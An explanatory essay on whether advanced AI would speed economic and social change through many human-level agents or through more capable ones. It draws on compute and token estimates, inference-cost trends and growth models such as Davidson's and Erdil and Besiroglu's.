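# How advanced AI could speed up social and economic change: more agents or more capable ones

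## What would it mean for AI to speed up social and economic change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up economic and social change in two ways. Companies could run a very large number of AI systems that work about as well as people, which would in effect suddenly expand the workforce. Or they could build systems that do what no person can do. Both may happen at once, and people who write about advanced AI often treat them as the same thing, but they depend on different assumptions and face different obstacles.

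Suppose, for example, that a hospital can gain either a thousand competent doctors or one doctor who can cure a disease that nobody else can cure. The thousand doctors would soon clear the waiting list but could not help patients with that disease, while the one doctor would save those patients and leave the waiting list about as long as before. Which is worth more depends on what people in the district are dying of, and on whether a thousand competent doctors, given time and laboratories, would eventually find the cure themselves.

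### Growth rates and explosive growth

Economists usually measure the pace of economic change by the growth of output, the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. World output is called gross world product. Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate lead to large differences in output over time. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and grows by about a third in a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and multiplies almost fourteenfold in a decade.

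World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 summary of his research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Estimates that he calls highly uncertain suggest that ten thousand years ago, it took about 3,000 years to double. He calls growth of 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate, "explosive." Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify; at ten times the pace, they would have taken seven years. Explosive growth would not require every field to speed up that much. Fundamental physics could continue at today's pace if other sectors sped up enough to make up for it.

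Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth more strictly. World output, adjusted for inflation, must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. An economy that falls from 100 to 60 in a disaster and climbs back to 90 the next year has grown by 50%, but it is still smaller than before the disaster. Neither definition implies that explosive growth is good. Davidson says its value would depend on how it affected human welfare and the planet.

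Output can double because people make twice as many things or because they make things worth twice as much. The hospital's thousand doctors raise output mostly in the first way, by giving more of the existing treatments, and the exceptional doctor raises it in the second. National accounts combine both in one total, so a growth figure alone does not show which one caused the growth.

### What output leaves out

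Social change here means change in institutions, laws, norms, knowledge and the distribution of power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century compressed into a decade. Alongside penicillin and the transistor, they list decolonisation, feminism, the spread of human rights, fascism and state communism. These social changes have no price, so they don't count directly towards economic output, although they all affected it.

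Suppose the thousand doctors all answer to one owner, who decides which patients they see. The hospital's output and accounts may be the same as they would be under a public board, but the owner now has a power over the town that nobody had before. If the cure is cheap and replaces years of expensive care, it could lower measured output for a while, even as longer lives disrupt pensions, inheritance and the length of careers.

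*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) surveys growth scenarios and quotes an extreme one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Even readers who reject that forecast can accept that the largest possible change could arrive with no warning in the growth figures.

### Agents, their number and their capability

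In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that makes choices. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the standard account, in which an agent is rational if it acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the action with the best expected result. A chess program fits that description, but the agents that could change an economy are a narrower class. They are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

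The number of agents is how many run at the same time, regardless of what each can do. Capability is which tasks an agent can do and how well. A superhuman agent outperforms the best people at the work, not just the average worker. If a hospital hires new doctors who are all slightly better than the typical doctor, it still gains mainly in number.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, rather than to train it. Efficiency is how much useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. If a data centre has the inference compute for a thousand agents, and engineers halve the compute each agent needs, the same machines can run two thousand. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes better algorithms as if they added to the owner's stock of hardware. Greater efficiency therefore increases the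 number of agents that can run, but does not by itself let an agent do anything new. Similarly, a doctor who cuts each consultation from twenty minutes to ten can see twice as many patients, but cannot treat any more diseases than before.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. In the model, efficiency is the output that one unit of computing power yields on an automated task. Capability is the share of all research tasks that AI can perform, which is narrower than the sense used here because it leaves out how well AI performs them. Progress in AI technology raises efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, but these two effects can differ in strength. An AI developer could therefore get far more output from the same computing power while the share of human-only tasks barely falls.

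MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can often use the same technical gain to run either more copies of a model or fewer, smarter ones. They also observe that users currently tend to pick models close to the best available. They give no figures, but this suggests that, for much paid work, people do not consider many weaker models an adequate replacement for a strong one.

Popular descriptions blur the difference between more agents and more capable ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) uses in describing where AI agents may lead. The phrase implies both that there will be many agents and that they will be highly capable, but either could come true without the other.

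### Faster, more numerous or better in kind

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the classic distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though it is not necessarily faster at the work they can do.

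In these terms, comparing more agents with more capable ones means comparing the collective form with the quality form. But Bostrom's definition of the collective form, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, requires the system as a whole to vastly outstrip every existing thinking system, including today's companies and governments, across many very general fields. A thousand extra doctors fall well short of that, since they are more of what hospitals already have. Still, a large number of ordinary agents could change an economy long before they amounted to a superintelligence of any form.

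Making agents faster falls between adding more agents and making them more capable. For work that divides into separate pieces, an agent that runs ten times as fast is worth about as much as ten agents. One surgeon working at ten times the normal speed can get through the same list of operations in a day as ten normal surgeons. But only the fast surgeon can help a patient who needs a ten-hour operation finished within an hour. According to the reading group's notes, a single fast worker also avoids the effort that members of a group spend on communicating. On that reasoning, a fast system can do anything that a comparable group can. A partial exception in the notes is that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

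Existing companies show what large numbers of people can achieve together and where numbers fall short. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a firm can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could, because the work splits into many human-sized parts. The same article says that ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have invented general relativity. Nobody has tested this, so the example is only an intuition, but most people who argue that quality matters have something like it in mind.

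Bostrom also held that the forms differ less in the long run than at the start. Each is especially good at certain tasks, which he called its direct reach. But each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. The thousand doctors might train or discover the one who finds the cure, and the exceptional doctor might design a way to train thousands. The comparison therefore depends partly on the timescale, because a large group of agents that cannot substitute for a more capable one this year may be able to produce one in ten years.

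Actual proposals also combine larger numbers of agents with greater capability. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial general superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and they allow that such a system may consist of millions of interacting copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives an estimate in which number, speed and capability all increase. It starts with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and ends with 30 million, each thinking four times faster than at the start and far more capable. Readers cannot tell from such a forecast how much of the resulting change came from the increase in number.

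### Substitutes, complements and diminishing returns

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as when one family doctor covers for another. They are complements when each needs the other. A surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist, so a hospital that hires only surgeons will soon have some who cannot work.

Most real cases lie somewhere between, and economists place them on a scale with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Above one, the inputs are substitutes. Below one, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the total. The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Take two activities that matter equally to a hospital's output, and let one of them expand a hundredfold while the other stands still. If they are drug treatment and surgery for the same illness, with an elasticity of 2, economists' standard formula has total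 output rise about thirtyfold. If they are diagnosis and surgery, with an elasticity of one half, output does not quite double, and no further expansion of diagnosis, however large, would take it past double. (The elasticities are invented for the illustration.)

Diminishing returns follow from the same logic. When one input grows and the rest stay fixed, each addition yields less than the one before. In Davidson's example, giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise world output, but after ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing, because laptops need people to use them. AI that could do the work of the people using the laptops would remove that particular limit, and much of the economic argument for explosive growth starts from this possibility.

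The exceptional doctor faces limits too, since she needs nurses, drugs and beds and can only work so many hours a day. The difference is that she provides something the hospital had none of before, and that no amount of its other inputs could replace.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Returns to research seem to diminish over time as well as with the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) split economic growth into the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity growth it is supposed to deliver had if anything slowed. Output per unit of research effort had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years (Moore's Law), the industry needed more than 18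 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found much the same decline in medicine, where they measured research against falling death rates from cancer and heart disease.

For the economy as a whole, they measured "researchers" by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, not by counting people. The general pattern is still familiar to people who work in laboratories. One member of the *Superintelligence 5* discussion, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first Nobel-winning experiment was fairly simple. He had done some of the easy experiments himself. A few years later those were gone, and a publishable result required stacking flawless sheets of different materials and then destroying the base beneath them.

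Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they report that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research input than they used to, and that patents still go along with productivity growth about as closely as before. The decline is in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell. This evidence does not refute Bloom and colleagues, because a patent count treats a trivial improvement and a breakthrough alike, but it does suggest that the obstacle could lie between an invention and its use. If ideas have become harder to find, a million additional researchers would still find some, at a falling rate. If the obstacle comes after invention, additional inventors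 would mostly add to the backlog of unused inventions.

In the hospital example, whether a thousand doctors can replace one exceptional doctor depends largely on why nobody has found the cure. Finding it may take a long search through candidate drugs, which the thousand could divide among themselves, each able to recognise success. In that case, enough doctors will find the cure, and the exceptional doctor only saves time. Or the cure may depend on an idea that none of the thousand would have, or would recognise if a colleague proposed it, and then hiring another thousand doesn't help. Most work that AI agents might take over has not been sorted into these two cases, so it is still unclear when more agents can substitute for more capable ones.

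## How many AI agents could be run, and how fast could they work?

A company that owns a trained model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of about three-quarters of a word, and an agent reasons, writes and operates its tools by generating them. The basic estimate is a division:

number of agents = tokens per second the chips can generate ÷ tokens per second one agent uses

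*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and trends, estimates the first quantity for the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that customers had bought by the end of 2025. These chips provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing the total by 35 gives the last column here.

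| Text read and written per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents at 35 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips could run 570 million agents or 14 million, depending only on how much text each agent has to keep in context. An average coding request contains about 25,000 tokens, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. But an agent that spends half its time waiting for a program to finish uses half as many tokens, so the chips can run more agents.

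### From agents to workers

A running agent does not necessarily do one person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tries to estimate how many people's work OpenAI's AI models could do, using figures from 2025. OpenAI then had about 480,000 "H100 equivalents" for running models (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit), enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 needs roughly 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages is about 20 trillion, and Epoch's median estimate is 19 trillion.

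It is harder to decide how many tokens equal a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and by that measure OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That lowers the figure to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the model can do. An older method, which divides the computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000 workers for the same hardware.

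Agents can also work through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many chips could be equipped with the expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and multiplies that by the number of agents per chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the best current models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

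With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Choosing this model multiplies the number of agents by between 11 and 58. Whether the extra agents make up for any loss of capability depends on the work, and can't be determined by counting the hours they work.

### Ten agents or one that is ten times faster

An agent that thinks ten times as fast as an ordinary one can finish a single job sooner than ten ordinary agents could, but it has to wait just as long for anything outside its control. Suppose a research project takes 60 hours of thinking and 40 hours of waiting for experiments. Ten ordinary agents, each with its own project, finish all ten projects after 100 hours. The fast agent finishes its first project after 46 hours, and if it works on the others while it waits, it can finish all ten within the same 100 hours. An agent a hundred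 times as fast as an ordinary one would still need about 41 hours to finish its first project, because the experiments take 40. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects advanced AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit it.

Current AI speeds are hard to compare with a person's because agents can use so many tokens on a task. In Epoch's spot checks of spring 2026, leading models produced between 30 and 60 tokens per second, compared with about 8 for a person at 380 words a minute. But if an agent needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, then at 35 tokens per second in a single stream it takes between 48 minutes and eight hours. How much faster newer models are depends as much on how concisely they reason as on how fast the chips run.

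Running agents faster also takes more hardware per agent. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory, and a single read can serve many users. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for short requests, a rack of 72 chips reaches its highest total output at about 870 simultaneous users. By the same formula, cutting the number of users to 87 would make each one's output only about 1.4 times as fast, while the rack's total output would fall by 86%. Specialised chips could improve this trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, relies mostly on them when it projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

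### How fast the number grows

Suppose a company can run a million agents. Over a year, its installed compute grows 2.5-fold, and better software cuts the compute needed to run each agent by a factor of 2.5. The company can now run 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 million agents, and after three such years about 244 million. This holds only if it keeps running the same kind of agent. If it moves to a model that needs three times as much compute, or lets each agent think three times as long, the number of agents grows about twofold in the first year instead of sixfold.

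The hardware half of this example is close to what Epoch AI has measured. According to its *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Its data on chip production show that the total stock of AI computing power has grown somewhat faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Agents need memory as well as arithmetic, and memory has recently improved faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

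That pace may not last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same research, attributes much of the gain to one change of chip generation. In Epoch's model, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of its predecessor, the H200, but moving to Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, should multiply capacity by only 2.2. When Epoch checked its model against a real system, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

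### The argument from training hardware

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever trains a human-level system would already have enough hardware to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky made this argument before reasoning models existed, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He considered an AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Using an existing report's estimates of the computation needed to train and run such a system, he estimated that the computing power used to create it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of employees at Intel or Google.

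Other estimates are lower. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words per second. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a model around 2027 will be able to run millions of copies of it.

Published figures also allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 300 billion operations per token, within the range given above for GPT-5, the same amount of computation would generate about 1.7 quadrillion tokens. If a worker gets through 240,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, that is 28 million years of work. Using the token counts from METR's tasks instead gives between 0.8 and 8 million years. These estimates mix two companies' models and ignore that chips run less efficiently when serving users than when training models. They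 still suggest that the argument holds for current systems, though with millions of workers rather than hundreds of millions.

The main objection is that reasoning models need far more compute to run. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and often do best when the chain is longest. If human-level work takes thirty times as many tokens as Karnofsky's estimate allowed, the number of copies falls from 300 million to 10 million, which is still several times the 2.1 million people employed by the world's largest employer. If it takes a thousand times as many, the number falls to 300,000. With a fixed amount of hardware, the owner has to choose between letting each agent think longer and running more agents.

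### Whether running costs stay high

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the higher running costs will persist. AI companies now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes Ord's view that this training improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A company spreads the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for a longer output every time.

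Ord's numbers come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

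In a February 2026 reply, Epoch accepts that hard tasks often need many steps, which cost money every time, but disputes that the cost stays high. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of them. In December a newer model reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better training methods could change the slope.

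Epoch concedes that the fall in cost may slow. Models below some size may not make good general agents, however well their developers train them. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones also tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the measured trend may overstate their abilities.

The reply is convincing about capabilities that already exist. An agent that only a few companies can afford this year may be cheap enough to run by the million in two years. But Ord's point still applies to the newest agents, which may need longer outputs than any before them and won't be cheap at release just because the price of last year's abilities is falling. A company that wants a very large number of agents will therefore usually run a model less capable than its best one.

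### Price per token and price per finished task

A buyer cares about the price of a finished task, which can move quite differently from the price of a token. If an agent uses 500,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million, each attempt costs $5. If one attempt in four succeeds, a finished task costs $20 on average, plus the cost of identifying which attempts succeeded. In the FrontierMath comparison, each token became nearly three times as expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three because the number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine.

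Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of tokens from models of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline depends on the level of performance, and elsewhere Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Estimates of the total cost of reaching a benchmark score come closer to the price of a task. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws on a large set of current and historical prices, finds that this cost has fallen five- to tenfold a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A September 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman, which Epoch AI summarises, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and finds that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023.

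There is much less evidence about actual work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But many jobs have no such price yet. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Paying for more tokens from the same models would help an employer who needs that standard only if repeated attempts eventually produced acceptable work and somebody could recognise it.

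MacAskill and Moorhouse use price and hardware trends to estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it equalled that of all human researchers. They estimate that the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and efficiency about tenfold, so AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The combined effort of people and AI would therefore rise about thirteenfold in the first year after parity, with AI accounting for nearly all of the increase.

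The factor of ten for efficiency is probably somewhat high. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, so multiplying the fall in price by the growth in hardware counts some of that improvement twice. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year. Removing this from the five- to tenfold fall in price reported in *The Price of Progress* leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. Multiplying that by the 3.3-fold growth in the total stock of compute gives 11- to 22-fold annual growth in the number of agents that could be run. Some of the remaining fall in price reflects competition between sellers, not efficiency, so the true figure could be lower still. Even 11-fold growth would be extraordinary by the standards of human research, although it doesn't show how much the additional agents would discover.

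### How many agents run today

Counts of agents in use are far below these totals. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At 35 tokens per second, the company's total output would keep about 28,000 agents busy around the clock, or roughly one for every three employees.

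The same article cites an estimate that AI providers worldwide processed a total of 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, including the text that models read. If models read 8 to 25 tokens for each one they write, the output would be enough for 5 to 16 million simultaneous streams. Most of these are probably not agents. Google accounts for about a quarter of the tokens, and many of its requests are summaries of search results.

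### Chips, memory and power

An advanced AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins the two. In 2025 the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, according to Epoch AI. A company with the money for more agents may therefore be unable to buy the parts needed to run them.

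Memory also limits what each chip can do. While an agent works, the chip stores a record of everything in the agent's context and rereads it for every new token. Longer contexts need more memory, reading time and arithmetic. This is much of the reason the estimate at the start of this section fell from 570 million agents to 14 million, and it affects long, complicated jobs most.

Electricity also limits how many agents can run. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own results on this test as about 61,400 for the GB300 and 2,600 for the older H200. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts at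 the start of 2026. At Nvidia's rates, 10 gigawatts would run 26 million agents on H200s or 614 million on GB300s. New chips can therefore greatly increase the number of agents without new power stations, but replacing the old chips takes time. Adding power is also slow, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. The leading companies can keep growing faster than the total only until they hold most of the world's AI compute.

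Demand for AI may be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI projects that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year, while token use has been growing about tenfold a year, though much of that growth may come from small models. If demand is outgrowing supply, the price of the largest models will rise, and Epoch expects developers to reserve them for valuable work such as coding while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

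## Why might a larger number of AI workers make the economy grow faster?

For most of history, a society that grew more food could support more people, which made it more likely that someone would find a better way to grow food. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from this feedback loop between output, population and new ideas. The loop should make growth speed up over time, and the estimates of world output that he uses show this pattern. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

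The loop ended around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but didn't increase their number. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and American income per person has since risen by a fairly steady 2% a year.

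AI workers, meaning agents that do the work of employees, could restore the feedback loop between output and labour because money can buy them. People don't have twice as many children when their country's output doubles, but a company that doubles its revenue can buy twice as many chips and run twice as many agents. In Davidson's simplest case, AI robots can do any job more cheaply than a person, so total labour is human labour plus AI labour. Output then pays for more labour, which produces more ideas and more output, as it did before 1880.

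Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He gets this figure by multiplying the chance that somebody builds sufficiently advanced AI in time (over 30%) by the chance that explosive growth would follow (over a third). In the most thorough survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey included no information about advanced AI and no questions about unlikely outcomes, so it is weak evidence of how those experts would judge this argument.

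### Doubts about the historical record

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. The best-known version of the claim comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, whose figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But a single transition from slow to fast growth would explain this at least as well as a long acceleration, and would give less reason to expect growth to speed up again.

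Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1600. The long-run series in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is based on population estimates and crude guesses at income per person, so it cannot settle whether it was. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, objects that Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, when the loop only requires it to rise with output. In Roodman's estimate, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. But he allows that growth may have accelerated in bursts, and he calls the data very bad. Karnofsky's best guess, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the record fits an accelerating pattern reasonably but ambiguously.

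Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on ancient output figures. He compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the order of their technology levels exactly matched the order of their starting populations. The probability of that match occurring by chance is 1 in 120. However, larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the cause.

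If growth was flat before 1600, it is harder to argue that larger populations produced faster growth in the past. That would weaken the argument about AI but not refute it, because the argument depends mostly on whether output can buy workers and how much those workers would add. Economists can study both questions with modern data.

### What ten times as many workers would produce

Economists often describe production with this formula:

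Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour. A is technology, or how much output the same labour and capital can produce. The exponent a is a number between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input according to what it adds, a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and 1−a is the share that goes to workers.

Suppose the labour share is 0.65, so that a is 0.35, and AI workers suddenly make the total labour force ten times as large while capital and technology stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5. Each worker produces less than half as much as before because ten times as many workers share the same equipment.

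Once capital has also grown tenfold, output is 10^0.35 × 10^0.65 = 10 times its original level. The owner of one hospital could build nine more like it and staff them the same way. Technology doesn't have to improve, since ten hospitals can use the same treatment as easily as one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once capital has caught up.

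These are one-time gains. Output ends up ten times as high, but if nothing else changes, growth then returns to its old rate. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the growth rate lastingly. A large level effect can still look like explosive growth for a while. If output rises tenfold in less than about nine years, it grows by more than 30% a year on average. If the same rise takes 30 years, because companies are slow to build chips or to reorganise around agents, the average is 8%.

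### Workers that output can buy

The labour force could keep growing if the economy spent part of its output on new AI workers every year. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that invests a fixed share of its output in AI workers and ordinary capital, with no improvement in technology. Twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce twice the output, which pays for twice the investment. Growth therefore continues at a constant rate, which depends on how much labour the investment buys.

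Let c be the cost of an AI worker as productive as the average American employee. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With a saving rate of 20%, an AI worker can cost at most about $15,000. The estimated cost, based on chip prices and the computing power of the human brain, is also about $15,000, which leaves no margin for error. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, which is possible under some estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the same formula gives growth of at most 6% a year.

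The calculation also assumes that chips and machines wear out slowly. If they lose about 30% of their value a year, the saving rate has to be 40%, which some East Asian economies have reached. The 40% figure may be more realistic, since the cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies for physical work. But the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in just over eight years. The argument is therefore stronger if human-level agents arrive in 15 years than if they arrive now.

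### How ideas make growth accelerate

With fixed technology, accumulating AI workers can make growth fast but can't make it keep speeding up. For that, the additional workers also have to improve technology. Economists often describe the production of ideas like this:

dA/dt = d R^l A^(1−b)

The left side is how much technology improves per unit of time. On the right, R is the number of researchers, human or AI, and d is a constant that stands for how productive research is. The exponent l measures duplication of effort. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of their work overlaps. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate at which technology grows:

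growth rate of A = d R^l A^(−b)

If l is 0.5, to take an illustrative value, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). The value of l greatly affects how many researchers it takes to speed up progress. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find puts the ratio of l to b at about one third, but Trammell and Korinek point out that both numbers could be high or both could be low.

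| l | Pace with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 22 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times as many |

The faster pace doesn't last if the number of researchers rises only once. Suppose l is 0.5 and b is 1.5, which fits the ratio of one third, and technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers jumps tenfold. Growth rises to 3.2% and then falls as the easier discoveries run out. After about 46 years, technology has slightly more than doubled and its growth is back to 1%. The world keeps the better technology, but it needs still more researchers to maintain even 1% growth.

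In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Likewise, in the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while the saving rate and the share of resources devoted to research mainly affect the level of output. Because the human population is growing more slowly, these models imply that economic growth will slow too.

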